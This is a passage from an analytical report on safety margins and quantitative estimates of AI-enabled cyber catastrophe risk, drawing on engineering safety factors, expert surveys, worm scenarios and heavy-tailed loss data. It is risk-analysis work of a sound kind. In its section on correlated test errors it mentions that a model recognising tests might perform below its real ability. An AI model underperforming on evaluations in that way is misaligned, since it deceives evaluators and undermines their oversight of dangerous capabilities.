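Bridge A is about 700 times more likely to fail. To make it as safe as bridge B without making its steel or traffic more predictable, engineers would have to raise its average capacity to 200 tonnes, a factor of 2.

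Building codes deal with part of this problem by applying safety factors to cautious values instead of averages. Clausen and Cantwell's *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (2007) describes a common method that uses a load that only 5% of loads exceed and a strength that only 5% of structures fall below. For bridge A, the load is 133 tonnes and the strength is 125 tonnes, so it fails the check even without a safety factor. For bridge B, the load is 112 tonnes and the strength is 134 tonnes, which leaves a safety factor of about 1.2.

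The chances of failure in the table also depend on the margin following a bell curve. Suppose the margin instead follows a heavier-tailed curve with the same average and standard deviation (Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom). Bridge A's chance of failure barely changes, from 2.3% to 2.0%, but bridge B's rises about a hundredfold, to 3 in 1,000. Hansson notes that engineers often have too little test data to tell which of two curves describes a material, which is one reason they still use safety factors.

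The shape of the curve also affects how much extra margin a more severe harm requires. The Duke University notes suggest minimising the cost of construction plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure. Suppose each additional standard deviation of margin costs $1 million. With a bell curve, the best margin is about 3.5 standard deviations if failure costs $1 billion and 4.6 if it costs $100 billion, so a hundredfold increase in severity justifies a margin only a third larger. With the heavier-tailed curve, the same increase raises the best margin from 4.9 standard deviations to 15.9. To decide how large a margin a cyber catastrophe requires, we therefore need to know something about the tail as well as how costly the catastrophe would be.

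The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005) calls "safety margin" a fuzzy term because engineers use it both for the distance from a plant's calculated performance to the regulator's limit and for the distance from that limit to actual failure. AI policy has both gaps too. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing models at the critical level of ability and also within a certain margin of it, which gives warning before a model reaches the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes setting the threshold itself at roughly the "substantial" level of harm, some way short of "severe". Comparing two companies requires looking at both gaps, because a low threshold with no margin below it can be as strict as a high threshold with a wide margin.

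### Whether probabilities should replace safety factors

The comparison of bridges A and B seems to support dropping safety factors and regulating the probability of failure directly. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* took this position, calling the probability of failure the "only rational quantitative measure" of safety. Some regulators have moved in this direction. Since 2017, the standards for the main Dutch flood defences have set a maximum probability of flooding. Engineers may still check a levee with a simpler method based on factors, according to *Reliability-based partial factors for flood defenses* (2020).

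Hansson defends safety factors by listing what they guard against:

- heavier loads than expected
- weaker materials than expected
- a flawed theory of how the structure fails
- a way of failing that nobody has thought of
- human error, for example in the design

With enough data, engineers can describe variations in loads and materials statistically. The other items are mistakes in the analysis or in how people applied it. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

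Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the analysis may be mistaken and a mistake would be disastrous. The example shows that the probability a model produces is often not the one to act on. Probability may still be the right measure, because an analyst who allowed for even a small chance of a serious mistake would get a higher probability of sinking, and the lifeboats might then be worth their cost.

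Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. Probabilities are especially useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, while safety factors are indispensable against dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collect 24 safety principles from the engineering literature and sort them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, designs that fail safely, and procedural safeguards. They argue that these practices make more sense once we separate risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not.

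Clausen and Cantwell treat a safety factor as a practical method for reaching decisions, not as a definition of what makes a decision right. They compare it to the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. The rule reflects facts about brakes and reaction times, as well as the value of arriving sooner, but a driver can follow it without thinking about any of these. This seems a good defence of safety factors in fields with long experience, such as driving, or construction, where builders have learned from collapses which factors were too small. There is no comparable record for AI models that could help someone bring down a power grid, so a safety factor of 2 would be closer to a guess.

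### Defence in depth

A safety margin makes one barrier stronger than it should need to be, while defence in depth adds further barriers in case that one fails. Hansson describes Sweden's plan to seal nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. By the usual standards of risk analysis, this is more than the hazard requires. But if the copper fails for a reason nobody foresaw, the clay and rock may still hold the waste.

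*RG 1.174*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide to assessing changes at nuclear plants, requires a change to be consistent with defence in depth and, separately, to maintain sufficient safety margins. The guide describes four layers of defence in depth: a robust design, prevention of core damage if something goes wrong, containment of radioactive material, and protection of the public through measures such as evacuation. However, another NRC document counts safety margins among the measures that make up defence in depth.

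Extra barriers help most when they fail independently. If each of three barriers lets through one attack in a hundred, the three together let through one in a million. But if one attack in a thousand exploits a weakness that all three share, about one in a thousand gets through, however well the barriers work otherwise. The NRC calls this common-cause failure and recommends diversity as a defence, such as using equipment from different manufacturers. One unpatched computer could let NotPetya compromise both patches and passwords, so the two were not independent defences.

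A strong barrier can also make people neglect the others. Hansson notes that the *Titanic* carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board because people believed its watertight compartments made it unsinkable.

Experts disagree about how many barriers are enough. In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter to the NRC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" had blocked changes supported by risk analysis. The letter distinguishes a structuralist, who requires certain barriers whatever the calculated probabilities, from a rationalist, who uses barriers to make up for gaps in the analysis. If the analysis were good enough, a rationalist might conceivably accept a reactor with no containment building. The two views should conflict less over AI misuse, because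 risk analysis there has such large gaps that a rationalist would also want several barriers.

### Conservative assumptions

A conservative assumption is a deliberately pessimistic number an analyst puts into an estimate, whereas a margin is the gap between the finished estimate and the limit. Both reduce the chance of unknowingly exceeding the limit, but a reader can see the margin and may not notice the conservative assumption.

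The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the British nuclear industry, gives the example of an accident in which a worker's dose is 15 millisieverts on the best estimate and 60 on a conservative one. If the limit is 20, the best estimate leaves a margin of 5 and the conservative estimate exceeds the limit by 40, although the plant is the same. The guide advises analysts to cut hidden pessimism where possible so that they can demonstrate a larger explicit margin.

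Too much pessimism can be dangerous, because it leads to extra inspections and maintenance that may expose workers to more radiation than they prevent. It can also be embarrassing. At one site, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, and the operators installed a lock to keep people out whenever fuel was present. When they tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the radiation was too low to trigger the lock.

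AI evaluators make a conservative assumption when they judge a model as if attackers could switch off all its safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises this for some thresholds. The assumption is reasonable for a model whose files anyone can download and modify, but it may greatly overstate the risk of a model that stays on the company's own computers. A company that makes this assumption should say so, or readers cannot tell how much caution is already built into the result.

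### The precautionary principle

A safety margin requires a limit and an estimate, whereas the precautionary principle concerns whether to act when the evidence may be too poor for a reliable estimate. Under the best-known version, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version is weak because it rules out one excuse for inaction without requiring any particular action. Under a strong version, regulators must restrict an activity that might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the restriction is expensive. Some strong versions also require anyone proposing the activity to prove that it is safe.

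In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson showed that versions of the principle share a structure. Each specifies how bad the possible harm must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what people must then do. Manson argued that a version that requires action whenever a catastrophe is merely possible defeats itself, because the remedy might also cause one.

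The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a broader form of this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every option carries risks, so the strong principle forbids all of them, including doing nothing. Strict approval rules for medicines keep dangerous drugs off the market but also delay drugs that would have saved lives. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. The same difficulty arises with an AI model that is good at finding software flaws. Releasing it could help someone carry out another NotPetya, but withholding it could leave open a flaw that defenders would have fixed.

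The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when the principle applies. Drawing on John Rawls, he argued that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome if decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. He also required the threats to be realistic, which excludes Pascal's mugger. Many decisions about AI models do not meet the condition about gains, because defenders care a lot about finding flaws before attackers do. A decision to publish a model's files might meet it if restricted access would provide nearly all the same benefits.

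Daniel Steel, another philosopher, keeps the principle more general in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* but requires precautions to be proportionate. A version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it, and people should prefer whichever of the remaining precautions has smaller drawbacks. If any conceivable catastrophe is enough to trigger the principle, it forbids both releasing the flaw-finding model and withholding it, so it cannot justify either. A version that requires a plausible mechanism and some evidence might forbid unrestricted release while permitting release to vetted defenders. Steel's test answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis, but people still have to judge how much evidence is enough.

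A safety margin largely avoids the paralysis because decision-makers can widen or narrow it as they learn more. But it can create new risks. The Safety Case Forum describes a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid with four cooling coils, enough to cool the hottest liquid the designers expected. The tank then got too cold, so the operators took two coils out of use. A later review found that liquid could have leaked into an unused coil and flowed out past the shielding when someone reopened it.

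### Ability has no natural unit

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls for companies to use safety margins, but the engineering idea may not work for AI misuse. One difficulty is measurement. Engineers can subtract a bridge's load from its capacity because both are in tonnes. An AI company can't do the same subtraction if its threshold is the ability to give a novice substantial help with a sophisticated attack and its evidence is a score of 40% on a set of hacking exercises.

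Expressing the threshold as a test score only partly solves the problem, because the safety factor depends on which exercises the test includes. Suppose a test has 50 easy exercises and 50 hard ones. A model solves 38 of the easy ones and 2 of the hard ones, while a model at the threshold would solve 45 and 5. On the whole test the scores are 40 and 50, a safety factor of 1.25. On the hard exercises alone they are 2 and 5, so evaluators can double the apparent factor to 2.5 by dropping the easy exercises.

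The thresholds are often vague. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, find that companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders have trouble comparing them or verifying whether a model has crossed one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that many thresholds do not specify whether the user is a novice or an expert. It also criticises companies for comparing new models with earlier AI systems instead of with what people can do without AI. Compared with earlier systems, each new model may add only a little risk, even as the total keeps growing.

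Evaluators can still rank tasks by difficulty and add safeguards when a model succeeds at a task somewhat easier than the dangerous one. This gives a warning, but measuring how far the model is from the dangerous capability requires a common unit. For cyber and biological misuse, Anterola and colleagues use expected harm. Differences in expected harm are meaningful, but they depend on uncertain estimates of how likely and how large the harms are. For AI that automates AI research, the paper bases the threshold on the observed rate of AI progress. A company could also measure a margin in time. If it expects its models to reach the threshold in six months and needs four months to prepare safeguards, its margin is two months.

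### Attackers adapt to the margin

The formula for the reliability index treats load and capacity as independent. That is roughly true of a bridge, where heavy lorries are no more likely to cross the weakest beam than any other. It is less true of attacks, because attackers look for weaknesses. People also respond to safety measures in ordinary engineering. Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later, but unlike attackers, they weren't trying to cause harm.

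Suppose a company has twenty safeguards, each with a reliability index of 2, which means a 2.3% chance of containing a gap. If their faults are independent, an attacker who tries one at random has a 2.3% chance of getting through, but an attacker who can try them all has a 37% chance. With an index of 4, that 37% falls to 0.06%, so wider margins are still very useful. But these figures hold only if attackers use methods like those in the company's tests. When a filter blocks one way of phrasing a request, attackers try others, and past attempts become a poor guide to future ones.

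A safety margin is still useful against attackers who adapt, but it no longer gives a reliable probability of failure. A company might show that its safeguards withstood a skilled team for twice as long as it expects real attackers to persist. It would then have good reason to think that an attack would take considerable effort, but it could not calculate the chance of one succeeding as an engineer can calculate the chance of a bridge failing under ordinary traffic. It would also have to repeat the test, because attackers learn from one another. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends margins that allow for models becoming cheaper, more accessible and more expert between reviews.

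### Errors in different tests can share a cause

Repeating a measurement reduces error only if the errors are at least partly independent. If each of n tests has a standard error σ, and the errors have a correlation ρ with one another, the standard error of the average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Leaving aside the problem of units, suppose the threshold is 150 points and ten tests, each with a standard error of 20 points, give a model an average score of 100. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 6.3 points. This puts the model nearly eight standard errors below the threshold, and the chance that its true score is above the threshold is less than one in 100 trillion. That probability should not be trusted. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the standard error is 14.8 points and the chance is about 4 in 10,000. A thousand more tests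 would reduce the standard error only to 14.1 points.

Several AI tests can be wrong for the same reason. The same team may write all the prompts and miss a technique that would bring out much more of the model's ability. A model that recognises tests might also perform below its real ability on all of them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises evaluators to collect a larger sample when the confidence interval overlaps the threshold. This helps with errors due to chance, but not with a technique that every test has missed.

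The lesson from common-cause failure in nuclear plants also applies to AI evaluations. Evaluators can reduce shared error by using different teams and different kinds of evidence, such as automated exercises alongside trials in which people use the model. The margin must then be wide enough to cover the shared error that remains. Evaluators must judge how large that error is, because agreement among the tests does not reveal it.

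### Stacked margins multiply

Suppose an evaluation team doubles its estimate of a model's ability in case the tests missed something. The forecasting team then doubles the number of attackers it expects, and the team that sets the limit halves the acceptable risk. If risk is proportional to both ability and the number of attackers, the combined safety factor is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, though perhaps nobody decided that the overall factor should be 8.

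Other fields also multiply conservative assumptions together. Toxicologists often take the highest dose that had no observed harmful effect on animals, divide it by 10 because humans may be more sensitive, and divide it by 10 again to protect unusually sensitive people. Clausen and Cantwell list further divisors for short studies and missing data. In the nuclear industry, the Safety Case Forum warns that if analysts make each of three inputs ten times worse than the best estimate, the estimated dose is 1,000 times too high. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on toxic waste sites for distorting the agency's own risk targets. However, some members of a National Academies committee argued that the agency should judge its default assumptions on conservatism as well as scientific plausibility.

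Whether a combined factor of 8 is excessive depends on how the errors are related. Suppose each factor of 2 covers the error in its own step 95% of the time, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, they will seldom all be large in the same direction, and a single factor of 3.3 covers the combined error 95% of the time. A factor of 8 covers it 99.8% of the time, which is far more caution than intended. But if all three errors have the same cause and always occur together, the full factor of 8 is needed to reach 95%.

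Safety factors therefore remain usable for AI misuse, but teams should not each add one without telling the others. Each team can report its best estimate with a range and say which errors it may share with other teams. The final decision-maker can then set one overall margin.

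## How likely and how large an AI-enabled cyber catastrophe is

Setting a safety margin requires an estimate of the risk, and nobody can yet put a reliable probability on an AI-enabled cyber catastrophe. But since late 2025, several groups have published estimates and shown how they follow from their assumptions. The groups generally agree that AI raises the risk, but some of their estimates of the increase differ by a factor of ten or more. The estimates also cover ordinary cybercrime much better than very large attacks.

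### Building an estimate in six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, argues that the capability thresholds in most frontier safety frameworks measure only the source of a risk. The harm also depends on who the attackers are, whom they attack and how. The paper's method is meant to support claims such as "if a model scores above this level, we can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack.

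The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. The nine scenarios range in sophistication from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 tricking a small firm into paying a false invoice to a leading state agency stealing secrets. The others include data theft, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of electricity utilities.

The analysts then split the yearly loss in each scenario into four factors:

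expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The analysts split the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives, such as getting in or moving between machines. An attack works only if every necessary step works, so they multiply the chances of the steps. Five steps with a 50% chance each give an overall chance of 3%. If AI raised each chance to 60%, the overall chance would be 8%, so modest help at every step can more than double the number of successful attacks.

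Third, the analysts estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They use police, government and industry data, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. This baseline lets them calculate marginal risk, the risk that AI adds.

The fourth step is to choose evidence about what a model can do. Murray and colleagues used two tests: Cybench, which has 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programmes in which companies pay outsiders to find them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and measured each model's ability by the hardest one it could complete. The best systems of late 2025 solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

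Nobody has data linking these scores to crime, so the fifth step is to ask experts. A typical question is how likely a ransomware gang would be to complete a certain step if it had a model that could solve a certain exercise. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers, a procedure known as a Delphi study. Nine of the 43 experts invited took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, covering that scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

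For the other eight scenarios, the analysts asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different imaginary experts, and had a human expert check for implausible numbers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) proposes a fuller version in which the simulated experts also share their reasons and revise their answers. Murray and colleagues had tried a second round and found that it made little difference.

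Finally, the analysts put everything into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. Entering a test score changes every factor that depends on it. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the loss. After many repetitions, the losses show how likely different totals are, given what the experts believe. Using one expert's answers for each run matters because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the rest.

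### What the nine scenarios show

Murray and colleagues found that the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest in the scenario in which an amateur sends false invoices, because models are good at writing personal emails and researching victims. Increases were generally larger still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both tests. The analysts had already left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, which makes the seven-out-of-nine result less striking.

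AI's uplift came mainly from bringing in more attackers in some scenarios, and mainly from improving their chances or increasing the damage in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, partly because attackers who try more often are more likely to be caught. Among the steps of an attack, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, although this varied a lot between scenarios.

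In the remaining two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, AI appeared to lower the risk. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average. At least part of the apparent reduction therefore comes from how the model produces estimates. Ranges like these would be a serious fault in estimates of heavy-tailed losses.

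These estimates are very uncertain. On the one scenario that both humans and the language model estimated, the humans' estimate of uplift could be more than ten times larger than the model's. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. If three such quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about 37 times lower. The eight scenarios that rely on the model alone may therefore understate the risk.

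The humans also disagreed with each other, and one apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. In the simulations based on their answers, a few very bad outcomes raised the average loss above the middle half of the results. The humans' uncertainty grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. The comparisons between scenarios and steps are more useful, for example to a defender deciding where to spend money.

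### What this method cannot show

The method is weakest on the most severe losses, because experts give a range around a typical value and few people can factor in a one-in-a-thousand disaster when they do so. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling the extremes separately. They also point out that a decision-maker may want to know the chance of exceeding a certain loss, which cannot be worked out from the expected loss alone.

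Multiplying a historical baseline by AI uplift also fails for attacks that have never happened. If no amateur has ever sabotaged a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, so the estimated risk is zero whatever the uplift. Analysts would have to estimate the new risk directly, without a historical record.

The models also hold defences constant while attackers improve, and they treat the factors as independent. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that both assumptions leave out effects that could completely change the answer. For example, many more people will try an attack if it becomes very profitable, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on security and governments may step in. The commenter thought it would be better to show experts everything known about a model and ask them directly how much damage to expect.

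SaferAI's team replied that people find narrow questions easier to answer, and that experts asked one broad question may each be imagining a different scenario. These are good reasons to ask narrow questions, but they don't show that multiplying the answers gives the right total. The team plans to use both approaches. It has not yet compared its results with real incidents, and until it does, a direct estimate is a useful check on a calculated one.

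The most important omission for catastrophes is that none of the nine scenarios is an attack by a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, as NotPetya did.

### The chance of another NotPetya

Halstead and Righetti (2026) study that case in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They think attackers are held back mainly by the difficulty of writing what they call an elite exploit, which is code that takes over a machine without the victim clicking on anything, gains administrator powers, and works on more than ten million systems. The leak of EternalBlue was something like a test of this view, because within about two months attackers had used such exploits in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya.

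Between July 2025 and January 2026, the authors surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round. They first estimated the risk in 2026 if AI made no further progress. They then imagined that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write an elite exploit in three months, and that anyone could download the model without safeguards. These were the median answers:

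| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more, no further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, if AI can write elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if AI can write elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The superforecasters' 5% is close to the historical rate. From 2009 to 2025, two data-destroying worms each caused at least $1 billion of damage, and one of them, NotPetya, reached $10 billion. One $10 billion event in 17 years is about 6% a year.

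The expected damages are harder to believe. Past worms of this kind have cost around $1 billion a year on average, and Halstead and Righetti consider baseline figures ten times higher implausible. The respondents' treatment of extreme losses may partly explain the high figures. In both groups, the median estimate of the chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion was about 0.1%. That alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected loss, although nobody has described in any detail how a worm could do so much damage. In Halstead and Righetti's own model, which limits the damage from a worm to $150 billion, the effect of AI is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

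The experts' 41% also assumes that the capability exists and is freely available, so it is not a forecast for 2026. If there were a 10% chance of that in a particular year, the experts' other figures would imply about a 15% chance of a $10 billion worm. If there were a 50% chance, they would imply 26%. The risk depends heavily on how soon the capability arrives and whether anyone releases it without safeguards. The median expert expected the capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti think both dates now look too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company first offered only to selected organisations, is much better at writing exploits than earlier models.

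The risk may also be spread unevenly over the year, which a yearly average would not show. AI can speed up finding flaws, writing exploits and writing patches, but it does less to speed up how quickly people install the patches. In data from 2008 to 2014, it took around 100 days for half of users to install a patch, though users are probably faster now. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect the risk to rise mainly in the first three months after a more capable model appears. Defenders might start to gain after 6 to 12 months, as new software that AI has already checked replaces the old.

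Their model leaves out worms that change their methods as they spread. University of Toronto researchers have since built an experimental worm that uses AI to find different flaws on different machines, so no single patch can stop it, according to Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026).

Broader surveys also give high probabilities, but they are hard to apply to cyberattacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Assuming constant risk, that is 4% to 5% a year. But the question covered every kind of AI harm, and the threshold of 50 deaths is much easier to reach than the threshold of $100 billion of damage.

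### How heavy the tail is

Several researchers have tried to measure how heavy the tail of cyber losses is. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008, mainly in the United States, in which personal data was stolen or exposed. For incidents affecting more than about 70,000 people, the number affected followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1, a heavier tail than either of the Pareto examples given earlier. Incidents ten times as large were only about five times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes contributed about twice as much to the expected loss as the range below it.

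With an exponent below 1, the average loss is infinite unless something limits the size of the largest loss. In practice, the average keeps rising as the record gets longer, because a bigger incident eventually occurs. Maillart and Sornette found that the shape of the distribution stayed the same while the number of incidents first rose steeply and then levelled off. The shape was also similar for businesses, universities, governments and hospitals.

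Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) reached a different conclusion in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, a study of a later set of American data breaches. They found that breach sizes followed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. They also found that breaches had not become larger or more frequent over a decade, and that a few huge cases had given the impression of a trend. They too describe their distribution as heavy-tailed, so the two studies differ on how heavy the tail is. A log-normal distribution has a finite average, and its tail gets thinner further out.

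The difference is hard to see in the data but large beyond it. The table compares a Pareto distribution that has an exponent of 0.7 with a log-normal one chosen to match it for breaches of between 100,000 and 1 million records. (The log-normal has a median of 2,000 records, and one standard deviation is a factor of 20.)

| Share of breaches with more than | Pareto | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million records | 1.9% | 1.9% |
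| 10 million records | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 100 million records | 0.08% | 0.015% |
| 1 billion records | 0.015% | 0.0006% |

In a sample of a thousand breaches, we would expect about four to exceed 10 million records under the Pareto distribution and two under the log-normal, a difference that chance could easily reverse. The probability of a breach exceeding a billion records is about 25 times higher under the Pareto distribution than under the log-normal.

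The number of stolen records is also a poor measure of a catastrophe, which is likely to involve many organisations and to cost most through lost business. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) use a closer measure, insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They grouped the claims by event with a language model and found more than 150 events that had each hit at least two organisations. They ranked events by the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in the data from each year, because insurers' payments do not show the full loss.

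A Pareto tail was statistically plausible, and an event ten times as large was five to seven times as rare. This corresponds to an exponent between 0.7 and 0.85, in line with Maillart and Sornette. Henderson and colleagues extend the curve and expect an event a hundred times larger than the largest event in those years about once every 206 years, a yearly chance of about 0.5%. They expect such an event to cause losses of $100 billion to $250 billion.

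This estimate is the nearest thing to a measured probability of a cyber catastrophe, but it needs to be used carefully. The number of victims is only a rough guide to cost. The CDK Global incident, one of four events in the data that cost about $1 billion or more, ranked seventh by number of victims. A faulty software update caused another of the four, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, so the 0.5% includes accidents as well as attacks. The curve also extends a hundredfold beyond the data, where a Pareto and a log-normal distribution can give very different probabilities. Since most of the claims date from before attackers had capable AI, the estimate works better as a baseline than as a forecast.

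### How large the largest loss could be

With a tail this heavy, the expected loss depends on the largest possible loss. If the exponent is 0.7 and the smallest loss is $1 million, raising the upper limit from $100 billion to $1 trillion doubles the average loss. Analysts cannot determine the limit from records of past losses, so they construct scenarios instead.

Halstead and Righetti describe one that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019. In this scenario, called Bashe, an employee opens an infected email attachment. The malware encrypts computers across the company's network and then emails itself to everyone in the victims' address books. Lloyd's worked out three versions, of which these are the mildest and the most severe:

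| | Mildest | Most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's devices running the targeted systems | 43% | 97% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 613,000 |
| Computers encrypted | 30 million | about 73 million |
| Direct loss | $59 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect loss through customers and suppliers | $26 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $193 billion |

In the most severe version, the malware also deletes backups. Lloyd's assumed that around 15% of the computers at a typical infected company would be affected, and that cleaning each one would cost $350. Most of the total is lost business, and Halstead and Righetti could not tell what the estimates of those losses were based on. The scenario may be too mild in some respects. NotPetya disabled 70% or more of the computers at several victims, and a worm that doesn't need anyone to click on it might spread further than one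 that relies on email. But security has improved. Microsoft found no Windows 10 machine that WannaCry had compromised, and modern systems can often recognise a worm by its behaviour.

Halstead and Righetti also tried some rougher calculations. One started from a Ukrainian official's claim that NotPetya had destroyed 5% of the country's computers. Destroying the same share of the world's 2 billion computers, at $500 each, would cost $50 billion, although the report's table gives $25 billion. Another calculation multiplied WannaCry's cost per infection by the number of computers it might have reached with a few more hours to spread, and went as high as $3 trillion. Halstead and Righetti do not believe that figure, because defenders would disconnect machines as the worm spread, and a company that has already shut down with 10% of its computers infected would lose much less from the infection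 of the other 90%. They settle on a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm today.

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a cyberattack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption any cyberattack on a grid has caused. The report finds no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make such an attack possible, whereas a worm faces mainly one such obstacle.

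An attack could therefore plausibly cause a loss of about $100 billion, most likely through a worm. None of these studies explains how a single attack could cost $1 trillion, which is a good reason to give a loss that large a much lower probability. It is still worth including, because the scenarios share many assumptions and could all contain the same error.

### When the model behind the estimate is wrong

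Suppose a company calculates that releasing a model would add a one-in-a-million chance per year of a catastrophic attack. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) explained in *Probing the Improbable* why such a number cannot be taken at face value. It is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability is

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

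If the company estimates the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand, the total risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million. Ten of those eleven come from the possibility of a flaw. Even if a more precise calculation reduced the company's estimate to one in a billion, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million.

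The paper's main example was the claim that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could not destroy the Earth. The paper also cited the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which was far more powerful than predicted because the bomb's designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react.

Adding a second argument helps much more than refining the first, provided the two do not share the same weaknesses. If each argument independently has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. The total in the example would then be about 1.1 in a million. A company could combine tests showing that a model cannot write elite exploits with separate evidence that its safeguards would stop anyone who tried.

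A weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose the risk in the flawed case, and a critic who can choose any number can make anything look dangerous. Other evidence can limit the choice. Henderson and colleagues' 0.5% a year is a rough estimate for catastrophes from all causes, so the risk added by one model would normally be well below that, unless the model greatly changed what attackers could do.

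The correction matters most for very small estimates. A 1% chance of error can raise an estimate of one in a million elevenfold, but can move an estimate of 12% by only about one percentage point. For the models described above, which nobody has checked against real attacks, a 1% chance of a serious flaw would be optimistic. If a company used one of these models to claim a one-in-a-million risk, that figure would mostly reflect the company's confidence in its own analysis.

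### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

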